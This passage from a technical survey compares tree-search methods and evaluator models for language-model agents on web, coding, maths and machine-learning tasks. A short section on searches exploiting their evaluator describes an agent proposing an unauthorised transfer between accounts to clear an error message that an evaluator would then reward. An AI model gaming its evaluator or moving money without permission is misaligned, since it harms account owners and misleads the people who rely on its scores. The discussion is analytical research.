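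Fadeeva and colleagues therefore added a second evaluator that predicts the outcome. For each partial solution in the training data, they sampled ten continuations and used the share that reached the right answer as the training target. The evaluator can then predict the outcome without running rollouts during the search. Some systems combine several such scores, such as AlphaLLM, which Wei and colleagues describe as using a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward.

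### Checks by the environment

Tests and other checks by the environment avoid most of these problems, and they can cover more than code. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes training environments in which a program compares the site's database before and after a run. A language model then checks that the only difference is the change the task asked for. An unwanted second order would show up in the database even if the final page looked perfect. If a task only asks for information, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Neither check is possible on a live site, so there the developers used a language model that writes a list of criteria for the task and scores the trajectory against it.

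Rule-based checks tend to be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the official rules of several web benchmarks with expert judgements and found that the rules rejected successful runs over differences that didn't matter. In a search, a false rejection discards a good trajectory, but the search can still find another.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a shopping agent is choosing between product A, with a true value of 0.5, and product B, with a true value of 0.6. Each evaluator score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The search averages n scores for each product and picks the one with the higher mean. In the last column, the evaluator also scores A 0.2 too high every time, perhaps because A's title repeats the words of the request.

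| Scores per product | Chance of picking A, random error only | Chance of picking A, with A overrated by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 24% | 76% |
| 25 | 4% | 96% |

Averaging almost eliminates the mistake when the error is random but makes it nearly certain when the error is systematic.

Most real errors lie between these extremes. An evaluator that misreads one page may read the next one correctly, so part of the error averages out as the search scores different nodes in the same branch. If the errors have a standard deviation σ and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the mean of n scores is:

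σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ) / n )

If each score's error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the average score's error falls from 0.2 for one score to 0.106 for 25 scores, and it can never fall below 0.1. Sampling the same verdict 20 times, as EXACT does, reduces the randomness in GPT-4o's answers but doesn't correct a misreading of the page. Scoring new pages further down the branch reduces the error more, provided the evaluator doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

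### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how evaluator accuracy affects search. They used two kinds of task. One was to translate questions into SQL, the language of databases, with 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from the harder Bird. The other was to write Python programs for 500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B wrote all the programs, and three methods chose among them:

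- Re-ranking samples several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction rewrites the best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time.

The first experiments simulated evaluators with a set accuracy. A program with access to the right answer computed a true score s between 0 and 1. It reported s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

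Tree search did worse than both simpler methods on every dataset when τ was 0.8 or lower. Its accuracy rose sharply at τ = 0.9, where it began to overtake them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it had to complete every partial program before scoring it. Chen and colleagues tried scoring partial programs directly, but the language models had trouble judging unfinished code.

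They call their method a kind of Monte Carlo tree search, but unlike UCT it uses no visit counts, averages or exploration bonus. The search keeps partial plans in a heap, a data structure that always returns the highest-scoring item. A step's score is the maximum over its completions, and the search stops once a complete program enters the heap.

The simulated errors were independent, so averaging scores reduces their effect, while taking the maximum amplifies it. For example, a search might complete a dead-end step and a better step five times each, with τ = 0.8 and a 60% chance that each completion from the better step is correct. The dead end then gets at least one false score of 1 in 67% of cases. Ranking by the maximum puts the better step ahead only 32% of the time, and nearly all the other cases are ties. Ranking by the mean puts it ahead 82% of the time. A search with running averages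 might therefore have worked with an accuracy of 80%. The 90% threshold is good evidence about searches that rank steps by their highest score, but only weak evidence about UCT, which uses running averages.

Tied scores caused failures even with a perfect evaluator. On Bird, Chen and colleagues found 25 questions that iterative correction answered and tree search did not. In 12 of them, the search failed to pick the correct partial program from several with the same score. This can happen early in the search, when no completion is correct yet and every step scores 0. The scores then give the heap no basis for choosing a step. They would give UCT none either, but its bonus would spread visits across the tied steps instead of letting the search commit to one.

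Chen and colleagues then replaced the simulated evaluators with real ones, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher 76% of the time on both SQL benchmarks and 94% of the time on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B did so 58% of the time on Spider and 49% on Bird, the latter no better than chance. In half of the 50 Bird errors they examined, it had preferred a program that could not run.

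Two checks by the environment made the evaluator much more accurate. The first gave a score of 0 to any program that failed to run, and the second showed the evaluator the program's output. On Bird, they raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy as an evaluator from 49% to 80% and GPT-3.5's from 64% to 89%. The next table shows how the checks affected the final programs. Without any search, CodeLlama-13B correctly answered 62.3% of the Spider questions and 16.0% of the Bird questions.

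| Evaluator | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned to judge | 61.5% | 56.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| The same with both checks | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Simulated, always correct | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

With the fine-tuned evaluator, the two checks raised each method's accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points, but tree search still did slightly worse than re-ranking. With both checks and either GPT-3.5 or the original CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, tree search led by 0.4 and 1.7 points on Bird but trailed on Spider. Its only statistically significant lead over re-ranking came on Spider with the perfect evaluator. Tree search also took 266 seconds per Bird question with the fine-tuned evaluator and both checks, compared with 16 for re-ranking. On GSM8K, with GPT-3.5 and the checks,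 tree search reached 51.0% and re-ranking 47.6%. The difference was not significant, and tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 problems.

They also looked at the 28 Spider problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. Tree search failed on 17 of them because the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one, and on the other 11 because the search had stopped before finding a correct program.

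### Arguing both sides before the verdict

Yu and colleagues tried to make the evaluator less one-sided. In their debate version, they prompt GPT-4o once for reasons why the current state is promising, once for reasons why it isn't, and a third time, with both arguments included, for a final verdict. This could correct a systematic error, such as overlooking a wrong colour in a product photo, because one prompt is specifically for finding problems. However, the debate produces one verdict, while the single evaluator averages 20, so the debate protects less against random error.

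The table compares the two evaluators within the same search. The first three rows cover VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that require understanding images, grouped by how many steps a person would need. GitLab is part of WebArena.

| Tasks | Single evaluator | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3 steps) | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Medium (4–9 steps) | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| Hard (10 or more steps) | 19.9% | 23.6% |
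| GitLab | 20.9% | 23.5% |

Debate helped most on hard tasks and slightly hurt on easy ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to "over-thinking", since a model that has to argue against a good state will find problems that don't exist. Debate's less stable verdicts could be another reason. The differences are small. On VisualWebArena's classified-ads site, debate raised the success rate from 40.2% to 41.0%, or two more of the 234 tasks. On the GitLab tasks, it raised token use from 6.0 times a ReAct agent's to 8.8 times.

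### How well current models judge agents

In 2025, *AgentRewardBench* tested language models as evaluators of web agents, using trajectories that experts had reviewed. No model's precision exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories that each model accepted as successful had failed.

Newer models do better, but they still miss subtle failures. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions on a computer. Matching each recording with the other instruction produces a trajectory that looks finished but doesn't satisfy its instruction. In one example, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle and the recording showed a pentagon, coloured and exported as requested. Half of the recordings have 121 steps or more. The table shows how often each model accepted good trajectories and rejected bad ones on the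 harder part of the benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, so guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Accepts good | Rejects bad | Balanced accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, no tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
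| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |

The tools let a model choose which screenshots to view instead of receiving them all at once. They raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen's from 77.6% to 70.4%. The hard part consists of cases that three other models often got wrong, and all the bad trajectories are near misses. An agent that crashes or gets stuck in a loop should be easier to recognise. Models released since these tests may also judge better.

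For search, the rate at which the evaluator rejects bad trajectories matters more than the right-hand columns. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its trials and GPT-5.5 judges them at the rates in the table, 64% of the trajectories that GPT-5.5 accepts are real successes. If the agent succeeds in only 5% of its trials, the share falls to 27%. An evaluator's acceptances are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where search would be most useful.

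A search that scores nodes along the way depends on judging unfinished trajectories, which is a different skill from judging finished ones. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step agents took on 305 long computer tasks. The labels recorded each step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. F1 measures agreement with these labels as a score out of 100, here giving equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels.

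| Judgement | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the subgoal is complete | 94.3 | 97.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as people at recognising completed work, but much worse at the two judgements needed halfway through a task to decide whether a branch is worth continuing. Its errors on feasibility were also biased towards optimism, and more reasoning increased the bias. Human annotators marked 15.3% of the labels as infeasible, while the model marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning effort. Averaging its scores would not remove this bias and would be expensive, since judging all the trajectories once at the highest effort cost about $250, or 82 cents per task.

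Small or untrained evaluators can be more biased still. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model accepted almost every coding trajectory, including nearly all the failures. Fine-tuning made it considerably less biased. Other evaluators agree closely with people. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), a language model's verdicts on web tasks matched human labels in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the question. That model judged against a detailed rubric, which may explain part of the difference.

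### When a search exploits its evaluator

The selection effect that makes maximum backup risky also applies to whole trajectories. The more candidates a search generates, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator overrates. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepts 10% of the near misses in AgentHorizon. If an agent produces ten near misses and the errors are independent, GPT-5.5 has a 65% chance of accepting at least one. For Claude Opus 4.7, which wrongly accepts 24.6%, the chance is 94%. A search that stops at the first accepted trajectory would then return a failure.

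Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect in beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step and discards the rest. They compared it with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. On GSM8K, beam search guided by a PRM solved over 20% more problems than independent sampling with one solution, but it was behind with 16 and about 5% behind with 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, beam search guided by a value model lost its lead at four solutions and was about 20% behind at 32.

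They traced most of the failures to the evaluator. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had generated partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, then discarded them all. The losses were generally larger on harder problems and on problems unlike the training data. Counting a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is correct favours independent sampling, though, because someone still has to find the correct one. UCT never discards a branch, so it can return to one the evaluator underrated if the budget allows.

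Averaging has not been enough to make up for a poor evaluator, however. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that no PRM-guided tree search, including Monte Carlo tree search, beat sampling several solutions and returning the one with the highest score. The policy model often found correct solutions, but the PRM failed to rank them first. The PRM also became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. Among the tree searches, Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank, and it was the one that used PRM scores only for finished solutions. This suggests that waiting to score finished solutions can be worthwhile, even if it means playing out every trial.

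*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) reports that with a trained value model, one measure of solution quality peaked before the largest search budget on two mathematics benchmarks, but the average over all benchmarks kept rising as the budget grew.

The policy model can also exploit the evaluator's errors when it receives the evaluator's feedback. Li describes an agent that gets an error message about an insufficient balance and proposes to move money from other accounts without permission. The transfer would clear the error message, so an evaluator that checks only for such messages would give this trajectory a high score. Training against an evaluator raises the same problem, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists as a drawback of using PRMs in large-scale training.

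One remedy is to rely less on the exact ranking. Fadeeva and colleagues sample a next step and accept it with a probability equal to its PRM score multiplied by its predicted chance of success, so a step with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a 45% chance of being accepted. If the step is rejected, the program samples another. After five rejections, it chooses among the five by weight. It builds several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their answers. An overrated step is more likely to enter each solution, but it doesn't automatically displace every alternative, as it could in beam search. Across five reasoning benchmarks, this method had higher average accuracy than beam search or voting weighted by the evaluator's scores. The solutions came from small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved acting in an environment.

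## Accumulated statistics compared with static scores

Many language-model searches follow static scores instead of UCT's running statistics. These searches are simpler and often use fewer tokens, so the running statistics are worth keeping only if they lead to clearly better choices.

### Searching with scores given once

Tree of Thoughts searches over written reasoning steps, or "thoughts". In the Game of 24, a thought might combine two of the four numbers and list what is left. The language model proposes several next thoughts, then reads each partial solution and scores it. A depth-first version of the search follows one branch to its end before trying the next, and skips any node that scores too low. A breadth-first version keeps only the few highest-scoring nodes at each depth before going deeper.

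Beam search keeps a fixed number of nodes at each depth. In the earlier shopping example, the product pages A, B and C have first scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. A beam of width two keeps A and B and drops C. It then ranks the children of A and B together and again keeps two. If A's children score 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 and B's best child scores 0.50, it keeps two of A's children. The search then cannot return to B's branch, whatever it finds below A. But the amount of work is predictable, because the search never expands more than two nodes at any depth.

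Best-first search drops nothing. It keeps all unexpanded nodes in a queue ordered by score and always expands the one at the top, so it can return to an old branch when the newer ones look worse. The web agent built by Koh and colleagues uses a version of this:

1. It takes the page with the highest priority from the queue, and GPT-4o scores it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, or the agent has scored 20 pages, the search stops and the agent goes to the best page found.
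3. Otherwise, the policy model proposes up to five actions, and the pages they lead to join the queue.

A new page enters the queue with its parent's score, because the agent scores a page only when it takes it from the queue. Scoring every new page immediately would require more backtracking, which is slow because the agent has to replay its earlier actions.

This search can undo mistakes even without accumulated statistics. In one task, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the homepage and lost track of the task. With search, it tried several continuations, backed out of those that failed and found the second product by typing a new query. Across the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

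Averaging repeated verdicts can also make a static score more reliable, without any backup. Koh and colleagues tested this on 200 of the tasks, where the agent without search succeeded 24.5% of the time. Search raised this to 28.5% with one GPT-4o verdict per page, 32.5% with an average of five, and 37.0% with an average of 20. With the benchmark's true reward in place of GPT-4o, the same search reached 43.5%. Averaging 20 verdicts therefore tripled the gain from search, although each average covered a single page and included nothing the search found below it.

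### The shopping example with best-first search

After A failed, the UCT search moved to B on its second simulation. Suppose A's page offers three versions of the product, A1, A2 and A3, which score 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. All three look right, but each purchase fails because the product is the wrong type. Ordinary best-first search, which scores each node when it is created, proceeds as follows.

| Step | Queue | Expanded | Result |
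|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.70, B 0.50, C 0.40 | A | adds A1, A2 and A3 |
| 2 | A1 0.65, A2 0.60, A3 0.55, B 0.50, C 0.40 | A1 | failure |
| 3 | A2 0.60, A3 0.55, B 0.50, C 0.40 | A2 | failure |
| 4 | A3 0.55, B 0.50, C 0.40 | A3 | failure |
| 5 | B 0.50, C 0.40 | B | leads to success |

In best-first search, the failure of A1 removes A1 from the queue but doesn't change the scores of A2 and A3. UCT counts the failure against their shared parent and moves on from the whole branch. The difference grows with the size of the misleading branch. If every node has five children and all the nodes in the two levels below A score above 0.5, best-first search has to expand those 30 nodes before it reaches B. That is more than the total budget of 20 in Koh and colleagues' agent.

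If A's children score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 instead, best-first search expands A and then B, so it recovers as well as UCT does. The children's low scores already reflect the problem, so the search can leave A without a failed purchase. Koh and colleagues' version would be slower here because A's children would enter the queue with A's score of 0.7, and the agent would use three more of its 20 expansions on them before turning to B.

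Running statistics therefore help most when real outcomes contradict the evaluator's initial scores. They can also mislead, because one failure in a branch counts as evidence against the rest of it. Suppose A2 is the right product and everything else fails. Best-first search buys it at step 3. UCT leaves A when A1 fails, tries B and C, and returns to A only on its fourth simulation. The delay is short here, but it would be longer in a branch with one good path among many bad ones.

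The example also assumes that each trial ends in a true result, but many web agents have only the evaluator's scores to back up. If the search backs up A1's score of 0.65 instead of a failed purchase, A's average falls only from 0.7 to 0.675, so averaging doesn't correct the evaluator's error. With w = 1, UCT still tries B next, by 1.677 to 1.508, but only because B has fewer visits and so a larger exploration bonus. That bonus accounts for the whole difference from best-first search.

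### LATS without its statistics

LATS scored 63% on HotpotQA, but 42% when Zhou and colleagues replaced its Monte Carlo tree search with depth-first search. The depth-first version used the same number of nodes but had no UCT selection or backup. It pruned branches that the language model scored low, as Tree of Thoughts does. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

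HotpotQA suits UCT because every answer receives a true return. Each return is 0 until the search finds a correct answer and stops, so the averages can only fall. In effect, they reflect how often each branch has failed. A chain of reasoning that the language model rates highly no longer ranks first after it produces a few wrong answers. Depth-first search keeps no such record and leaves a branch only when the branch is exhausted or the scores are low.

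Depth-first search is a weak baseline, however. Zhou and colleagues did not test best-first search, which can leave a branch as soon as another looks better. The 21-point drop therefore combines the effects of losing the statistics and of rarely switching branches.

The paper reports both 39% and 49% for Tree of Thoughts, so the size of LATS's lead over it is also uncertain. The 39% figure matches one table's result for 30 trajectories instead of 50, so it may be mislabelled. One table also gives LATS 61% instead of 63%, so the lead was between 12 and 24 points.

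Zhou and colleagues also ran Tree of Thoughts and RAP, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, on several tasks with GPT-3.5. In these runs, neither method used observations from an environment to guide its reasoning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, answered from memory | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Game of 24 | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| HumanEval | 54.4 | 63.1 | 83.8 |
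| MBPP | 65.8 | 71.4 | 81.1 |

RAP scored 5 to 20 points higher than Tree of Thoughts on every task. But RAP also runs each trial through to an end state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. On the two programming tasks, LATS had a further advantage because it received test results.

In this paper, the running statistics did not increase the search's token use. On HotpotQA questions that the methods solved with ReAct prompts, LATS used about 173,000 tokens and Tree of Thoughts about 210,000.

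### Best-first search and UCT on websites

In their work on EXACT, Yu and colleagues compared Tree of Thoughts, Koh and colleagues' best-first search and plain Monte Carlo tree search (UCT), all using the same GPT-4o policy and single evaluator. Each search could propose five actions per page, look five steps ahead and run for five minutes before each real action. The table gives success rates, with token use as a multiple of ReAct's in brackets.

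| Site | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | Best-first | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 28.6% | 30.7% (3.2×) | 30.3% (3.1×) | 33.8% (4.2×) | 37.6% (7.2×) |
| Reddit | 13.8% | 19.5% (4.7×) | 16.7% (4.2×) | 21.9% (5.4×) | 23.8% (9.5×) |
| Shopping | 23.2% | 29.2% (4.3×) | 28.3% (4.0×) | 30.3% (5.1×) | 29.4% (8.9×) |
| GitLab | 11.3% | 14.1% (4.6×) | 14.1% (4.3×) | 13.8% (3.0×) | 19.9% (5.7×) |

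Monte Carlo tree search lost to best-first search on Shopping, although Yu and colleagues write that it consistently did better than the other methods. The loss matters because Shopping has 466 of VisualWebArena's 910 tasks, compared with 234 for Classifieds and 210 for Reddit. Over the three sites, Monte Carlo tree search completed about 275 tasks and best-first search about 266, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Monte Carlo tree search has a larger lead, about 6 points, on GitLab, which is part of WebArena.

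Results for the same method vary between papers. On Classifieds, Koh and colleagues reported 26.5% for their best-first agent, while Yu and colleagues measured 33.8% using the same version of GPT-4o and the same limits on depth and width. This 7.3-point difference is almost twice the lead of Monte Carlo tree search on that site.

Monte Carlo tree search also used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens as best-first search on every site, so some of its lead may come from looking at more pages. The table does not show how best-first search would have done with the same number of tokens.

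Monte Carlo tree search beat best-first search by 47.8% to 45.9% on tasks that take a person one to three steps, and by 32.5% to 29.6% on tasks that take four to nine. On the hardest tasks, which take ten or more, it lost by 16.5% to 18.4%. The exploration bonus may be one reason. Yu and colleagues gave it a weight of 1, which is enough to keep visit counts nearly equal in a short search. Best-first search can instead follow one promising path down to the depth limit, which should matter more when the goal is far away. But this is a guess, and the difference on the hardest tasks is small.

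Yu and colleagues also read 80 randomly chosen runs of their full system, which adds written reflections and the debate evaluator. It did better than best-first search on ten of the tasks (12.5%). They credited 60% of these wins to the reflections and 30%, or about three tasks, to UCT's balance between exploring and exploiting. The success rates are consistent with this ranking. With the single evaluator, switching from best-first search to Monte Carlo tree search raised success rates on the three VisualWebArena sites by an average of 1.6 points, and adding reflections raised them by another 2.2.

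### Searching over subplans instead of clicks

A single click often gives little evidence of whether a plan will work. *PLAN-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes each branch of the tree a subplan, such as "Filter results by price", which may take several clicks. A planner model proposes three subplans at each node, and UCT selects one. An operator model then carries it out on the site, one action at a time. The planner's prompt lists earlier subplans and whether they worked, but not the individual clicks.

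After each subplan, the evaluator makes two judgements, and the reward is their product:

R = micro-score × macro-score

The evaluator compares the page before and after the operator acts, and gives a micro-score of 1 if the operator did what the subplan asked and 0 if it didn't. The macro-score is the average of several estimates, between 0 and 1, of how close the agent is to finishing the whole task. If the subplan was to apply a filter, the filter worked and the macro-score is 0.6, the reward is 0.6. If the filter never took effect, the reward is 0 even when the macro-score is high. The backup is the same as in ordinary UCT.

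When the micro-score is 0, the agent uses another prompt to diagnose the failure and rewrite the subplan. The new version takes a different approach if the idea was wrong, or keeps only the first part if the subplan was too long.

Zhang and colleagues ran beam search and Monte Carlo tree search on WebArena's 812 tasks, using each method to search over single actions and over subplans.

| Model | A branch is | Beam search | MCTS | Difference |
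|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | a single action | 45.5% | 45.8% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | a subplan | 50.0% | 55.3% | +5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | a single action | 29.3% | 29.3% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | a subplan | 34.8% | 38.8% | +4.0 |

With GPT-5-mini, Monte Carlo tree search added about two tasks when it searched over actions and about 43 when it searched over subplans. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the same pattern appeared with a second model.

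The size of the search helps explain this. The budget was 10, and with three children per node, the first two levels alone contain 12 branches. A search over clicks therefore hardly gets past the second click, few branches receive a second visit, and the evaluator has to score pages that are still far from the goal. The averages then contain little beyond the evaluator's initial scores. In a search over subplans, two steps can cover most of a task, so their rewards reflect real progress. The micro-score also reflects whether the agent could carry out the subplan on the site, which the planner could not know when proposing it.

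Tests with parts of the method removed support this explanation. The full method succeeded on 51.5% of tasks. With only the micro-score, the success rate fell to 47.6% because the agent kept choosing subplans that worked but did not advance the task. With only the macro-score, the search used almost twice as much of its budget, much of it on branches whose subplans the agent had never completed.

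Up to half of the 5.3-point advantage over beam search may come from repairing plans rather than from UCT, if the beam search over subplans ran without repairs, as the description "standard" suggests. Removing the repair step from the tree search lowered its success rate from 51.5% to 49.0%. On map tasks, Monte Carlo tree search over subplans did worse than beam search with both models, by 3.0 points with GPT-5-mini and 1.0 with Qwen. Those tasks used the live OpenStreetMap service, while the other sites were local copies.

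Good statistics also don't make up for weaknesses elsewhere in an agent. With GPT-4o, PLAN-MCTS completed 39.2% of WebArena's tasks, while WebOperator completed 54.6%. WebOperator uses best-first search but handles backtracking and risky actions more carefully.

### Agents that write machine-learning code

In the web experiments, the first score is a model's rating of a page. But an agent that writes machine-learning programs can run each program and measure how well it predicts. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compares selection rules in this setting. Its agents attempted 22 past Kaggle competitions, which are contests to build the most accurate model, with 24 hours for each. Each node is a complete program, scored by five-fold cross-validation, which trains the program on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, five times,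 with a different fifth held out each time.

They compared three ways of choosing the next program to work on:

- Greedy search always improves the program with the best score.
- Monte Carlo tree search follows UCT from the root, creates five revisions of the program it reaches and backs up their scores as running averages, without rollouts.
- Evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of programs, picks parents with a probability proportional to their scores, and sometimes combines two of them.

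Greedy search is the static method here, since later failures never lower a program's score.

Toledo and colleagues separated the selection rule from the *operators*, the prompts that make the language model draft, improve or debug a program. They started with the operators of an earlier agent, AIDE. Replacing AIDE's greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search made almost no difference with the exploration constant at 0, 0.25 or 0.75. Evolutionary search brought no gain either. The search's choice of program hardly matters if the operators keep producing similar ones.

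They then wrote new operators, called AIRA. When the model improves a program, its prompt now lists only the other revisions of that program, which encourages it to try something different. When the model debugs, the prompt includes all earlier attempts to fix the same fault, so that the model doesn't undo and redo the same change. They also prompt the model for simple ideas at first and more complex ones as a program accumulates revisions.

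The table gives the share of runs that would have won a medal with DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, over 20 runs per competition.

| Operators | Selection rule | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | greedy | 39.8% |
| AIRA | greedy | 45.5% |
| AIRA | MCTS | 47% |

The new operators added 5.7 points, while Monte Carlo tree search added only 1.5. Greedy search also won slightly more gold medals with this model. With OpenAI's o3, the two search rules won medals at about the same rate overall, but the gold-medal rate was 2.2 points higher with Monte Carlo tree search. The software around the agent had a larger effect than the search rule. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 45.9% of runs in Toledo and colleagues' environment, compared with 35.2% in the original benchmark results.

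A further experiment by Toledo and colleagues shows more clearly what the statistics contributed. The agents normally rely on validation scores, which do not always predict results on the hidden test data. In this experiment, they used the hidden test scores instead, both to guide the search and to choose the final program. The medal rate rose by 15 points for greedy search but by only 9.4 for Monte Carlo tree search, which would have put greedy search about 4 points ahead.

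Another experiment used the test scores only to choose the final program and left the search unchanged. Monte Carlo tree search still got its whole gain from the test scores, while greedy search got only a little over 60% of its gain. Errors in the validation scores therefore led greedy search to worse programs but did little harm to Monte Carlo tree search, which used averages and exploration. This fits the shopping example, where static scoring recovered badly only when the scores were wrong. Under normal conditions, however, this protection added only 1.5 points.

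In a repeat that ran for 90 hours, Monte Carlo tree search and greedy search performed about equally until around hour 50. Monte Carlo tree search then began to overfit, finding programs with better validation scores but worse test scores, and its medal rate fell. Greedy search's medal rate rose to about 53% before it also fell.

Maximum backup might have suited this task better than averaging, since only the best program counts.

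A later benchmark gives a less favourable result for UCT. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning problems, giving each agent GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. Three of the agents match the methods discussed here. Autoresearch is greedy and keeps a change only if the validation score improves. The AI Scientist v2 uses best-first search, with a written journal of past experiments in its prompt. AIRA uses UCT.

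Zou and colleagues measured improvement as a share of the score's full range, so raising accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as 0.10. After the runs, they divided the tasks into two groups, nine where code changes often helped and nine where they rarely did. The group averages below come from their results for individual tasks.

| Agent | Selection rule | All tasks | Changes often help | Changes rarely help |
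|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AI Scientist v2 | best-first | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| AIRA | UCT | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

AIRA came well behind overall. Two tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning, account for about 80% of its gap with Autoresearch. On tasks where changes rarely helped, AIRA did slightly better than Autoresearch, as expected if exploration helps most when the obvious next step fails. But best-first search did better than both, so UCT in particular isn't necessary for these tasks.

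The agents also differ in their prompts and memory, so the selection rule may not explain their different results. AIRA creates several revisions, five by default, each time it selects a program, so 100 experiments allow 20 selections. Autoresearch can build on each success immediately. Zou and colleagues ran each agent three times per task, and Toledo and colleagues warn that rankings can change considerably with fewer than 10 runs.

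Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and spreads out over several branches once it stops improving. It scored 0.208, slightly more than any of the six. It only checks whether the best score has recently risen, and doesn't use visit counts or average returns.

According to *AIRA_2* (2026), the original AIRA performs far below newer agents on 30 Kaggle competitions. The language model also matters a lot. When *MARS* (2026) reran AIRA with Gemini 3 Pro instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIRA's medal rate rose from 20.0% to 31.1%, a much larger gain than any change of selection rule produced in Toledo and colleagues' tests. UCT is still in use, for example in the agent that *MLEvolve* (2026) describes, which applies it with an exploration constant of √2 over up to 500 steps.

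### Why the gains differ

The gain from accumulated statistics ranged from 21 points in LATS to zero in the search over single web actions with Qwen. The best explanation is that the gain depends on how much information a trial adds to the first score. In LATS, the first score is a language model's estimate and the return is the true outcome, so there is a lot to correct. In EXACT, the return is another estimate by the same evaluator, so the average can repeat the evaluator's mistakes. PLAN-MCTS lies in between because its evaluator also produces estimates but checks whether each subplan was carried out.

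Toledo and colleagues found only a small gain, even though their returns are real measurements, because their first scores are measurements too. A program that scores well in cross-validation seldom turns out to be useless, so later results rarely overturn the ranking. The gain from accumulated statistics therefore depends on how much more reliable the returns are than the first scores, not just on how reliable the returns are.

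This explanation rests on few comparisons, and other differences between the studies could account for part of the pattern. The largest gain, 21 points, came from Zhou and colleagues' comparison with depth-first search, the weakest alternative, and might have been much smaller against best-first search. In EXACT, Monte Carlo tree search had more tokens, so its small lead may overstate the value of the rule. The evidence that UCT's statistics help at all is strongest for LATS and for the search over subplans, but in both cases something other than the statistics may have contributed.

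Someone building an agent can check in advance which situation applies by running a simple best-first search on sample tasks with known outcomes and counting how often its highest-scoring branches fail. If they fail often and the agent can observe the failures during the search, UCT can learn from them. If the agent can't observe them, improving the scores is the safer choice. Koh and colleagues gained 8.5 points by averaging 20 verdicts per page instead of using one, a larger gain than Monte Carlo tree search achieved over best-first search on any of the four sites in EXACT.

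## What happens as the search budget grows

Koh and colleagues' web agent did better when it averaged 20 evaluations of each page instead of using one. The extra computation could have gone into more simulations, more children per node, or several fresh attempts without a tree. The best choice depends on how much computation each option takes and on whether the search keeps improving as it grows, which it often doesn't.

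### What one search costs

Suppose a search runs S simulations. In each one, the policy model proposes b actions from a node, and the evaluator model gives each of the b new nodes e verdicts. If a rollout follows, a system such as LATS repeats this proposing and scoring at each of its d steps. The number of model calls is then:

calls = S · b · (1 + e) · (1 + d)

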